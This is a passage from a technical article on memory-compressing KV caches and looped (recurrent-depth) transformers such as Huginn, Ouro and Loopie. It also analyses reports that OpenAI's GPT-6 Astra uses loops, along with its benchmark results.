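Here c_j is the vector that the layer computes for token j, and a softmax over learned scores produces the weights s_j. The symbol ⊙ means that each number in the vector has its own weight. A merged entry can therefore take one of its 512 numbers mostly from the first token and another mostly from the third. Two kinds of layer alternate, with these settings in the larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

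| | Light compression | Heavy compression |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per entry | 4 | 128 |
| Entries for a million tokens | 250,000 | about 7,800 |
| Entries that a new token reads | The 1,024 best matches | All of them |

In the lightly compressed layers, a small extra network called an indexer scores every entry against the current token to find the best matches. Every layer also keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, which avoids the problem beacons have at the start of a chunk.

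At a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 10 percent of the cache of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and about 2 percent of what a common attention design would need. On MRCR, a test of finding things in a text of a million tokens, it scored 83.5, compared with 76.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92.9 for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's retrieval was stable up to about 128,000 tokens and then got worse. We can't tell from these scores how much the merging reduces accuracy, since the models differ in many other ways, but they rule out a collapse like the one Deng and colleagues found in exact recall. DeepSeek had the advantage of training its models with compression on more than 32 trillion tokens, compared with 3 billion for Deng and colleagues.

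DeepSeek's next model merges much less. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that the company has offered to customers since September 2026. It has 40 layers. The two at the bottom read only recent tokens, the next 18 merge two tokens into one entry, and the top 20 don't merge tokens at all. The cache is still only a quarter the size of that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two earlier models, because layers share their entries and store them as 4-bit numbers. The 18 layers share three sets of entries, and the top 20 share a single set. From the formats in the paper, one entry takes 356 bytes, including the key that the indexer uses. Each token of text then needs:

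(3 × ½ + 1) × 356 bytes = 890 bytes

A text of a million tokens needs 0.89 GB, or about 890 bytes per token, plus a small fixed amount for the most recent tokens. The old 7-billion-parameter design would need 524 GB. Merging four tokens into one throughout would have used only 356 bytes per token, but DeepSeek evidently thought the finer entries were worth two and a half times as much memory.

Choosing late has its own risks. In each layer that uses the indexer, a new token reads at most 512 entries, so if the indexer skips the right one, the model will miss a detail that is still in its cache. DeepSeek warns that such errors could weaken the model in situations the company hasn't tested. The base model roughly matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro on many other tests, but on LongBench-V2, a harder successor to LongBench, it scored 45.2, clearly below V4-Pro (51.5) and about the same as DeepSeek-V4-Flash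 (44.7).

DeepSeek has adopted the idea behind beacons, replacing several tokens with one trained entry, but not beacons themselves. It has since relied on that idea less. Other leading companies don't publish their architectures, so one of them could be using beacons without outsiders knowing.

### Less memory, the same depth

An ordinary transformer with enough memory can do everything that a model with beacons can do, and it is much better at exact recall. When both have the same small amount of memory, the model with beacons does better, because the ordinary model would have to drop the older text altogether. Judged by the first of the three questions, beacons are therefore only a useful modification.

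Activation beacons also open no new path for information. A layer reads the beacons' keys and values from the same layer of an earlier chunk, so information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, as it always does in a transformer. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash even removes some paths. Its top 20 layers compute their shared entries from the output of layer 20, so they can't directly read anything they computed for tokens before the latest 128.

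Unlike beacons, AutoCompressors feed the final hidden states of one segment into the bottom layer for the next, the same "down" path that Coconut uses. A 32-layer model reading 32,768 tokens in segments of 2,048 makes 16 passes, or 512 layers in sequence, compared with 32 when it uses beacons. Deng and colleagues found that the design with this path did slightly worse than an otherwise similar one without it. Their tasks mostly test memory, so the result is little evidence of what extra depth is worth, but it suggests that the path isn't worth having for memory alone.

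Beacons don't change the model's weights, so whatever it learns from a text disappears with the cache. A longer context can partly make up for this, but only while the text remains in it. A compression ratio of 8 saves seven-eighths of the cache at any length, so the cache still grows with the text, whereas linear-attention models have a memory of fixed size.

A constant factor can still decide what is practical. In the earlier example of checking a network for a route, the cache for about a hundred million written steps would fill 52 terabytes in the old design. At 890 bytes per token it would fill 89 GB, slightly more than one H100 chip can hold. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash can't run that calculation, because it stops at a million tokens. But its cache shows how far using less memory per token can extend written reasoning, the one addition so far that has produced very large gains.

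## Looped transformers: running the same layers again

Coconut feeds a hidden state back into the first layer at the next token. A looped transformer does this within a single token. It runs a block of layers, feeds the output back into the same block, and predicts the next token only after several rounds. Researchers also call this recurrent depth.

To do the ten-step digit sum in one pass, an ordinary transformer needs ten copies of the same operation in successive layers, and training has to produce each copy. A looped transformer could store the operation in two layers and run them ten times.

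### From the Universal Transformer to Huginn

Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, introduced the idea a year after the original transformer. Ordinary transformers often failed at simple tasks, such as copying a string, when the string was longer than any they had seen in training. Recurrent networks handled such tasks easily. The Universal Transformer therefore applies one layer again and again, always with the same weights. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) writes a round in two steps, which in simplified notation are:

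A = LayerNorm(H_t + Attention(H_t))

H_(t+1) = LayerNorm(A + FeedForward(A))

H_t holds the vectors at all positions after t rounds, and LayerNorm rescales each vector. In each round, the model also adds a signal to the vectors that identifies the round. The model scored 0.9 BLEU higher than the ordinary transformer on English-to-German translation.

The Universal Transformer could also learn how many rounds to run for each token, using a method that Alex Graves devised for recurrent networks. According to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), later versions mostly dropped this feature. One known flaw was that the penalty for extra computation corrected the weights only through the last round.

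Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a much larger looped model, Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two opening layers, a core of four layers that it repeats, and two closing layers:

e = opening(text)

s_r = core(e, s_(r−1))

prediction = closing(s_R)

The initial state s_0 is random, and R is the number of rounds. The core reads e, the output of the opening layers, in every round. Newton's method for square roots shows why this helps. It finds the square root of 10 by repeatedly replacing a guess x with (x + 10/x)/2. Starting from 1, the next guesses are 5.5, 3.66, 3.20 and 3.16. The formula needs the 10 in every round, and it reaches the same answer from any positive start. Huginn's states also follow similar paths from different random starts.

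Huginn stores eight layers and runs the middle four R times, for a total of 2 + 4R + 2 layers in sequence. With 32 rounds, that makes 132 layers, compared with 80 in Llama-3-70B.

During training, the number of rounds, R, varies at random around an average of 32. Most values are below the average and a few are far above it, so the core has to learn an operation that works for many values of R. The error flows back through at most the last eight rounds, which keeps training memory constant however many rounds the model runs.

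Geiping and colleagues also trained the same design with only one pass through the core. After 180 billion tokens, this single-pass model solved 2.2 percent of GSM8K problems using written reasoning, compared with 10.2 percent for Huginn. The gap was relatively smaller on SciQ, which mostly tests recall of science facts, where the single-pass model scored 73.2 percent and Huginn 80.6 percent. By the end of its training, on 800 billion tokens, Huginn solved 42.1 percent of the GSM8K problems with its full number of rounds and none with a single round. Huginn therefore relies on the repetition, but comparing it with the single-pass model is unfair because Huginn did far more computation on every token.

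### More depth for the same weights

A layer takes as much computation on its second run as on its first. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, a study from Meta, count the weights a looped model uses for each token, including repeats:

N_unroll = N + (R − 1) × N_loop

N is the number of weights used in one pass, and N_loop is the number inside the loop. The model needs about 2 × N_unroll operations per token in use and 6 × N_unroll in training. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ouro, a looped model built at ByteDance and several universities. The larger of its two versions has 2.6 billion parameters and runs all 48 of its layers four times. Each token therefore takes about as much computation as in an ordinary model with 10.4 billion parameters, and as much time as running 192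 layers in a row.

Looping can also enlarge the KV cache. As *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out, standard software stores separate keys and values for every loop. For Ouro-2.6B, with a width of 2,048 and two bytes per number, this comes to:

2 × 48 × 4 × 2,048 × 2 bytes = 1,572,864 bytes per token

That is three times as much as in the old 7-billion-parameter design. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro can reduce this by keeping only the last loop's keys and values while it generates its answer, though each loop still needs its own cache while the model processes the prompt. In a test with the smaller model, this lowered accuracy from 78.9 to 78.8 percent on GSM8K and from 82.4 to 80.4 percent on MATH-500. Keeping only the first loop's keys and values cut GSM8K accuracy to 18.7 percent.

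Looping therefore reduces the number of weights, the memory needed to store them and the traffic between chips during training. It also keeps most of the transformer's parallelism, because all positions in a text go through each round together. A model with 32 rounds runs the core 32 times, however long the text is. Coconut, by contrast, needs another pass for every thought in the chain.

A transformer looped a fixed number of times still has a fixed depth, so the theorem that confines transformers to TC⁰ applies to it too. Looped models can exceed this limit only if the number of loops grows with the input, though slow growth can be enough. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports a later proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a looped transformer with filler tokens as workspace can check a network for a route in on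 the order of log n rounds. The best known method using written steps needs roughly n² of them. If each round joins two known routes into one twice as long, 14 rounds cover routes of more than 10,000 links.

### Reasoning and memorisation at equal depth

If a looped model and an ordinary one run the same number of layers, the ordinary one has more weights and should do at least as well. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, tested this by training language models on 250 billion tokens. The last four columns show average scores on groups of tasks:

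| Model | Perplexity | Facts from memory | Questions about a given text | Mathematical word problems | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 distinct layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, run once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, run once | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

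The simple reasoning tasks include chains of assignments such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?". A model with four layers run six times did better on these than one with 24 distinct layers, despite having a sixth as many layer weights. The looped models were clearly worse at recalling facts from memory. A fact such as a person's birthplace has to be stored in the weights, and running the same weights again can't add it.

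The gain on word problems is less certain. When Saunshi and colleagues looped only the middle layers of a 12-layer model, again to a depth of 24, it scored 28.3, slightly less than the ordinary model.

They also found that an ordinary transformer can get much the same benefit. They trained a model of 24 distinct layers with a penalty that pushed the weights of each four-layer block towards those of the next. Its word-problem score rose from 29.3 to 36.4 and its simple reasoning score from 47.5 to 57.2, while memory for facts and perplexity did not get worse. The advantage of looping in these experiments seems to come largely from how it steers training. An ordinary model can represent the same computation but is less likely to learn it without the penalty.

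Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, compared the designs of Ouro and Huginn with distinct layers, training every model on 336 billion tokens:

| Model | TriviaQA (facts) | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 distinct layers | 25.2 | 39.9 | 29.1 | 12.8 |
| Ouro design: 28 layers, run four times | 28.5 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 20.8 |
| Huginn design: 8 layers, then 12 run eight times, then 8 | 29.4 | 49.8 | 59.5 | 29.2 |
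| 112 distinct layers | 38.8 | 54.9 | 64.2 | 47.6 |

The last three models are all 112 layers deep. On GSM8K, the Huginn design closes 87 percent of the gap between the models with 28 and 112 distinct layers, but on TriviaQA it closes only 31 percent. Looping closes less than half of the gap on MATH-500, which doesn't fit a simple split between reasoning and memory. Perhaps competition problems depend on remembered methods as well as on long calculations. The model with 112 distinct layers scored highest on all ten tests, so the study did not reproduce the advantage that Saunshi and colleagues saw for looped models over equally deep ones on word problems.

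### Ouro and Loopie

Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro, a family of looped models, on 7.7 trillion tokens. They report that the versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most tests. Part of this advantage probably comes from the training data. Ouro-2.6B scored 90.9 percent on MATH-500 before its final training in reasoning, against 62.3 for Qwen3-8B, but its later training stages included a lot of mathematics and worked solutions. After training in reasoning, it was slightly ahead of Qwen3-8B on OlympiadBench and clearly behind on AIME 2025, where it scored 50.3 percent against 66.7.

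More controlled tests support the claim that loops help a model use knowledge without storing more of it. Zhu and colleagues trained small models to memorise invented biographies, and the models stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without loops. They then trained models to evaluate long arithmetic expressions without writing out the steps. On expressions with up to 24 operations, a model with three layers run four times got 92.2 percent right, compared with 11.0 percent for three layers run once and 34.8 percent for twelve distinct layers.

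Ouro can stop early on easy tokens. After each loop, a small added network gives the probability of stopping there, and the model stops when the cumulative probability passes a threshold. If the probability is 0.2 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the cumulative probability after two loops is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.5 the model stops there. On MMLU, Ouro scored 66 percent with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 67 percent with four.

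Running more loops than in training is less useful:

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 3.0 | 52.0 | 70.3 | 64.7 | 56.3 | 39.0 |

Newton's method would stay at 3.16, but Ouro drifts away from the right answer. Its layers have learned a procedure with about four stages rather than an operation that can run for as long as a problem requires.

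Reinforcement learning, the source of the largest recent gains, did not work on Ouro at first. Fast software for generating solutions is designed for models in which every token takes the same path, but early stopping lets tokens take different paths. Training with a fixed four loops ran normally but did not improve the model. According to *Looped Transformers*, a later method that applies the reward to the predictions from every loop raised Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's MATH-500 score to 86.0 percent, compared with 71.6 percent when the reward applied only to the last loop. Both scores are for answers of up to 2,048 tokens.

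Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, object to comparing looped models with ordinary ones that have the same number of stored parameters. They say Ouro-2.6B should be compared with an ordinary model with 10.4 billion parameters, because looping multiplies the computation. They are right about the computation per token, but Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so by the formula above Ouro took less than a third as much computation to train as Qwen3-8B.

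Their own model, Loopie, came out in July 2026 and uses only two loops. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The larger version has 20 billion parameters, with 2 billion active for each token, and the smaller has 6 billion, with 0.6 billion active. Loopie runs each layer twice before going on to the next, so three layers run in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. In the smaller version, this order overtook the usual 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 after about 1.2 trillion training tokens.

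Gao and colleagues compared the larger Loopie with an ordinary model of 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active:

| | Ordinary model | Loopie |
|---|---|---|
| Stored layers | 48 | 27 |
| Layer runs per token | 48 | 54 |
| Width | 2,048 | 2,304 |
| Estimated computation in the layers | 1 | 1.42 |
| Training time | 1 | About 1 |

Loopie did substantially better. Both models trained for about the same time on the same hardware, but Loopie did roughly 42 percent more computation in that time. Because it stores fewer layers, it needed less memory for training, so each chip could process twice as many texts at once. This saves money for a company that pays for chips by the hour. But the result is evidence about hardware efficiency, and doesn't show that a repeated layer improves a model as much as a new one does for the same number of operations.

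### What a loop is worth

Scaling laws can put an exchange rate on loops. They predict a model's error from its size and training data, and for looped models they replace the real size N with an effective size. If the whole model loops, the three proposed forms are:

| Form | Effective size after R loops | With no limit on loops |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (Parcae, April 2026) | N × R | Grows forever |
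| Power law (Iso-Depth, May 2026) | N × R^φ | Grows forever, but ever more slowly |
| Bounded (Meta, September 2026) | N × (1 + κ₁(1 − e^(−(R−1)/κ₂))) | At most N × (1 + κ₁) |

The linear form treats a repeated layer as equal to a new one. In the power law, φ sets how much repeated layers count relative to new ones. If φ were 0.5, four loops would make a model with 1 billion parameters as good as one with 2 billion, but running it would take as much computation as running one with 4 billion. Any φ below 1 means that distinct layers improve a model more than repeated ones do for the same computation. The Iso-Depth study, by Schwethelm and colleagues, found that replacing distinct layers with repeated ones at equal depth always raised the error.

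In the bounded form, κ₁ sets the most that looping can add and κ₂ sets how quickly the model approaches that limit. With made-up values of 1.5 and 2, the second loop adds 59 percent of the model's size, the third 36 percent and the fourth 22 percent, and the total added never exceeds 150 percent. Chen and colleagues at Meta fitted all three forms to models with up to eight loops, then predicted the error of models with 16. The predictions were typically off by 0.009 for the bounded form, 0.031 for the power law and 0.257 for the linear form. This is good evidence that returns diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for a hard ceiling, because a test with 16 loops can't distinguish a ceiling from very slow growth.

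Mixture-of-experts models gain more from looping because the router can pick different experts in each round, so a second run needn't use the same weights. The Meta law lets κ₁ and κ₂ grow as the active share of the weights shrinks. In the largest experiment, on more than a trillion tokens, a looped model with 1.3 billion parameters in total matched an ordinary one with 2.9 billion on reasoning tests with the same training compute. At equal depth, Huang and colleagues' looped model with 8 billion parameters beat an ordinary one four times as large on GSM8K and matched it on MATH-500, but fell somewhat short on several other tests.

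None of this says whether the benefit grows with scale, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. The usual law for training computation C is:

error = E + A × (C/C₀)^(−γ)

A smaller A saves the same fraction of computation at every size. A larger exponent γ saves a growing fraction. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, note that of the earlier changes meant to make deep transformers use their depth better, none had improved the exponent. They then found some that do. This is how much more computation a standard transformer needs to reach the same error, at a budget of 10²⁰ operations:

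| Change | Advantage |
|---|---|
| Rescale the vectors between blocks and add the opening layers' output back in | 1.25 times |
| Also add loops partway through training | 1.36 times |
| Also add new, distinct layers partway through training | 1.55 times |

All three advantages grow with the compute budget. For growing models, Chen and colleagues project that the advantage reaches a factor of 2.7 at 10²⁵ operations. Growth with distinct layers works better than growth with loops, so the improvement in the exponent doesn't come from sharing weights. The change in the first row comes from looped models such as Huginn, but it works in a transformer without loops.

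Some evidence favours loops. Chen and colleagues mention a study of looped mixture-of-experts models by Wang and colleagues, which found savings that grow with scale, though its data and design were proprietary. Loops also looked better when training data was scarce. When a model read the same 100 million tokens ten times, adding loops let it reach the lowest error of a carefully tuned standard transformer with 2.2 times less computation. Extra weights would have helped the model memorise the repeated text, and loops add none. If good text becomes scarcer than computation, this advantage could matter more than the exchange rate.

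Even the projected factor of 2.7 is small next to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of about 77 for the transformer over the LSTM.

### Why many loops are hard to train

Huginn took three attempts to train. In the first, repeated mixing between positions made the hidden states at all positions almost identical, so the model predicted the same thing everywhere. In the second, the core learned to ignore the state from the previous round, so 32 rounds gave the same perplexity as one. The third run, with extra normalization in each layer and a lower learning rate, worked. Ouro started with eight loops, but its training error kept jumping, so Zhu and colleagues cut the loops to four.

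*DeepLoop* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the problem. Suppose a training step changes each of four distinct layers by one unit, and each change shifts the model's output by one unit. The output shifts by four units in total. If a single shared layer runs four times instead, and every run contributes the same one-unit change, the layer changes by four units. That full change applies in each of the four runs, so the output shifts by 16 units. With R loops, an update can be R times too strong.

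This is the worst case, because if the runs call for unrelated changes, the shared layer behaves much like distinct ones. DeepLoop guards against it by weakening each layer's contribution relative to the vector that passes through the layer. An earlier rule for ordinary deep transformers sets the ratio of contribution to vector at 1/(2√N), where N is the number of layer runs. DeepLoop uses 1/(4N). For 12 layers run four times, N is 48 and the ratio falls from 0.072 to 0.005. In models the size of GPT-2 small and medium, DeepLoop's rule lowered the error at every loop count above one. Nobody has published a test of it at the size of Ouro or Loopie.

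### What successive loops compute

A model might use each loop for one step of a calculation, or the loops might work together as one deep stack of layers. Geiping and colleagues plotted how Huginn's hidden states changed from loop to loop. For many tokens the state settled down, as in Newton's method. For others, including the "3" in a word problem about a three-egg omelette, it kept circling. These patterns show that the model processes tokens differently, but not what it is computing.

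*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for intermediate results in Huginn's rounds on arithmetic problems and found little sign of them. Extra rounds without written reasoning also did not bring Huginn's GSM8K score close to its score with written reasoning. So Huginn's loops don't replace a chain of thought, although the paper's methods could have missed intermediate results stored in an unfamiliar form.

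Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, used a task where every intermediate result is known. The model reads 16 links that form a circle, in scrambled order, and has to follow them for a given number of hops. From 3, four hops might lead to 11, 6, 2 and 9. They trained each model five times from different random starts:

| Model, 32 layers deep | Learning rate | Runs that solved the task |
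|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, run eight times | 0.001 | 5 of 5 |
| 32 distinct layers | 0.001 | 0 of 5 |
| 4 layers, run eight times | 0.0003 | 5 of 5 |
| 32 distinct layers | 0.0003 | 4 of 5 |

In the looped model, 11, 6, 2 and 9 became readable one after another, a few layers apart. When the researchers replaced the state partway through with one from a different starting point, the answer changed accordingly, so the model uses these results. The model with distinct layers also solved the task at the lower learning rate, but nothing beyond the starting point was readable in its first 25 layers, and then all four results appeared within about five layers. Two models of equal depth can therefore reach the same answers in different ways, and looping favours the step-by-step one. The looped models didn't always take one hop per loop, and their pace depended on how many loops they had.

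Large looped models can also learn readable steps if they are trained to produce them. Fan and colleagues put a row of filler positions between the question and the answer and ran a Llama model with 3 billion parameters over them several times. After each round, they added the last hidden state at each position to that position's input for the next round. They trained the model to match each position to the corresponding token of a written solution. On GSM8K, the model came within one point of written reasoning and reasoned 2.5 times as fast, or 6.9 times as fast when the solutions were in ordinary sentences. The method still needs written solutions for training, and GSM8K solutions are short, so longer chains would be a harder test.

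### Shared weights or a return to recurrence?

Looping can be seen as a way to save weights. An ordinary transformer with a separate copy of the repeated block for each pass can do the same computation, using more memory but no more compute. The loop therefore adds no path for information that this deeper transformer lacks. At equal depth, the ordinary transformer usually does as well or better, because training can make the copies differ.

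On the other reading, looping brings back the recurrence that Vaswani and colleagues removed in 2017, but along the model's depth instead of the text's length. Huginn's depth isn't fixed when training ends. It can loop 20 times on a hard token and 5 times on an easy one, which an ordinary transformer can't do. Some looped models also open a "down" path. When Ouro keeps only the keys and values of its last loop, the first loop at each new token reads the last loop's results from earlier tokens, so the chain of dependent steps grows with the text. Geiping and colleagues point out the same effect in Huginn when loops share a cache.

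The first reading fits today's larger published models better. Ouro runs four loops and Loopie two, and Ouro gets worse when run for more loops than it was trained with. In practice, looping changes which solutions a model tends to learn. This does affect reasoning, though Saunshi and colleagues got much of the same effect from distinct layers trained with a penalty. The second reading would become more plausible if models kept improving over hundreds of loops on problems that need them, or if looping's advantage for the same computation clearly grew with scale. Academic models are too small to settle whether the advantage grows with scale, which is why the reported loops in GPT-6 Astra matter.

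## GPT-6 Astra: a looped model at the frontier

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Two days earlier, the technology publication The Information had reported that the model uses recurrent depth. If the report is right, OpenAI has built a looped model far more capable than Ouro or Loopie.

### The report, the reply and the inference

In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) traces the claim to an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". The day after the report, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to the same post.

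Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, goes further, reporting that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping so that the model's reasoning would stay legible. That would confirm that Astra uses loops, but Kahn is paraphrasing and doesn't quote Pachocki saying it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions "any architectural changes" without saying whether there were any.

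OpenAI has stated a limit on depth but has not plainly confirmed that Astra uses loops. Astra probably runs some of its layers a few times, but this is an inference from the lack of a flat denial, which would have ended the argument.

Many designs fit within the factor of two. OpenAI never published GPT-4's number of layers, but if it had 100, Astra could run up to 200 layers for each token. These could be 200 distinct layers, 100 layers run twice or 50 layers run four times.

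Pachocki also didn't say whether he meant the depth of one forward pass or of a whole answer. The difference matters if the loops share a KV cache. Suppose Astra ran 50 layers four times and kept only the last loop's keys and values. As with Ouro, the chain of dependent steps would grow with the text, here by about 150 layer runs per token. After 1,000 tokens the chain would be about 150,000 layer runs long, and its results would not have to pass through the written words. Nobody outside OpenAI has shown that Astra works like this, and such a model would fit Pachocki's statement only on a very narrow reading.

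### ARC-AGI-3, with and without memory

Astra's most striking result is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9 percent for Astra and 7.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

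The two numbers come from different setups. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's release, reports that the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup dropped the oldest moves as well.

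OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the reasoning from one action to the next, and when the record grew too long, it had the record summarised instead of cutting off the beginning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for Astra in both kinds of setup:

| Model and games | Standard setup | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, headline score | 7.8 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3 | 38.3 |
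| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7 | 99.9 |

Within a row, the model has the same weights and layers, so the difference between the columns comes from the setup and is not evidence about looping. Keeping the reasoning almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score and removed nearly all of Astra's remaining failures. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI describes this memory as text the model wrote earlier, or a summary of it, and any transformer can read text.

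The fair comparison between the models is therefore 7.8 against 62.7, an eightfold increase. Both models had to work without memory, so memory can't explain the difference. Astra itself must be better, whether because of its training, its size or its architecture.

Astra's results also show how much memory can substitute for reasoning. ARC Prize tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent in the standard setup, but only from 96.7 to 99.9 percent when the model's reasoning was kept. The setting with no reasoning before each move scored 96.7 percent, although the model could still write notes as it played.

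Oddly, Astra scored higher in the standard setup with no reasoning (35.2 percent) than with a little (17.5 percent). Perhaps a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thinking in its notes, which the standard setup keeps.

In those notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but none as precise or dense. The shorthand resembles the abstract symbols that Ramji and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to use, except that a person can still work out what Astra's shorthand means.

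With its reasoning kept, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. It calls the result a step change but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

### An uneven leap

On other tests the gain over GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from enormous to almost nothing. These are some of the scores OpenAI published at launch:

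| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4 | 64.6 |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1 | 41.4 |
| Finding items in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0 | 97.6 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7 | 74.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 94.6 | 96.0 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |

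Models had little room left to improve on GPQA Diamond, but plenty on DeepSWE and the Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on that index. If Astra's architecture gave it a general advantage like the transformer's over the LSTM, one would expect a clearer lead.

In almost all of these tests, the models could reason in writing, which can make up for missing depth. Loops should help most when a model has to answer without reasoning in writing first.

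### Answers without written reasoning

Astra is much better than earlier models at answering without first writing out a chain of thought. OpenAI found that it can do a "greatly expanded" range of tasks this way, and that tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest a roughly tenfold increase in its time horizon without written reasoning.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a forum post, gives the details ("no-CoT" means without a chain of thought). It ran Astra on 37 benchmarks from the suite on which GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them, with a median gain of 12 percentage points. Here are some of the scores, in percent:

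| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract patterns) | 1 | 55 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond | 64 | 89 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| A-level questions, multiple choice | 81 | 89 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |

Turning these scores into a time horizon is difficult, because Astra got at least 98 percent on ten of the benchmarks and the suite has few long tasks. The usual curve, fitted to the 31 benchmarks with the shortest answers, gave 2.5 hours, with an uncertainty range starting at 13 minutes with no upper limit. The post then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, on the assumption that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour.

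One commenter objected that nobody knows whether Astra would score zero on such tasks, and that the data support only "somewhere north of 8 minutes". The objection seems right for the upper end of the range.

The average may also overstate Astra's ability. Sixteen benchmarks each give a usable horizon, ranging from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for a monitoring task. The median is only two to three minutes, close to GPT-5.5's overall figure. But this leaves out the benchmarks that Astra has mastered, including four on which GPT-5.5 scored only between 44 and 63 percent. Astra has improved unevenly at thinking without writing, becoming extremely good at some kinds of problem while remaining poor at others.

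Filler tokens still help Astra. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question raised its score in competition mathematics by 12 points, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 6 points from 300 numbers. If Astra does loop, looping hasn't made the extra token positions redundant.

### Chains of arithmetic

LatentMathBench, a small test that appeared after Astra's release, aims more directly at serial depth. A model reads the starting values of a few variables and then a list of steps that change them. It has to give one final value without writing anything else. A short example would be:

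a = 4, b = 7, c = 2

b = b − c, then a = a + b, then c = a − c, then b = c + a

The values are 5, 9, 7 and 16, and each step needs the result of an earlier one. The test measures how long a list of such steps can get before a model fails half the time. Astra managed lists about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and about seven times as long as GPT-4.

The test's author later found that part of this came from statistical shortcuts. On some long but simple lists, Astra could predict the result without doing every step. Multiplication and division make this easier because they limit the possible answers. For instance, if the last step multiplies by 6, the answer has to be a multiple of 6. The author therefore made two new versions of the test. One only swaps values between variables, and the other uses addition, subtraction and an operation on binary digits, none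 of which limits the answer like this. All the models scored lower, but Astra still led the others by a factor of about three.

Even the corrected versions don't measure pure serial depth. A model can shorten a list of swaps by combining steps in pairs, as with the shuffled cups in the section on written reasoning. The version with addition and binary digits is harder to shorten, so it is better evidence.

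### How much of this comes from loops?

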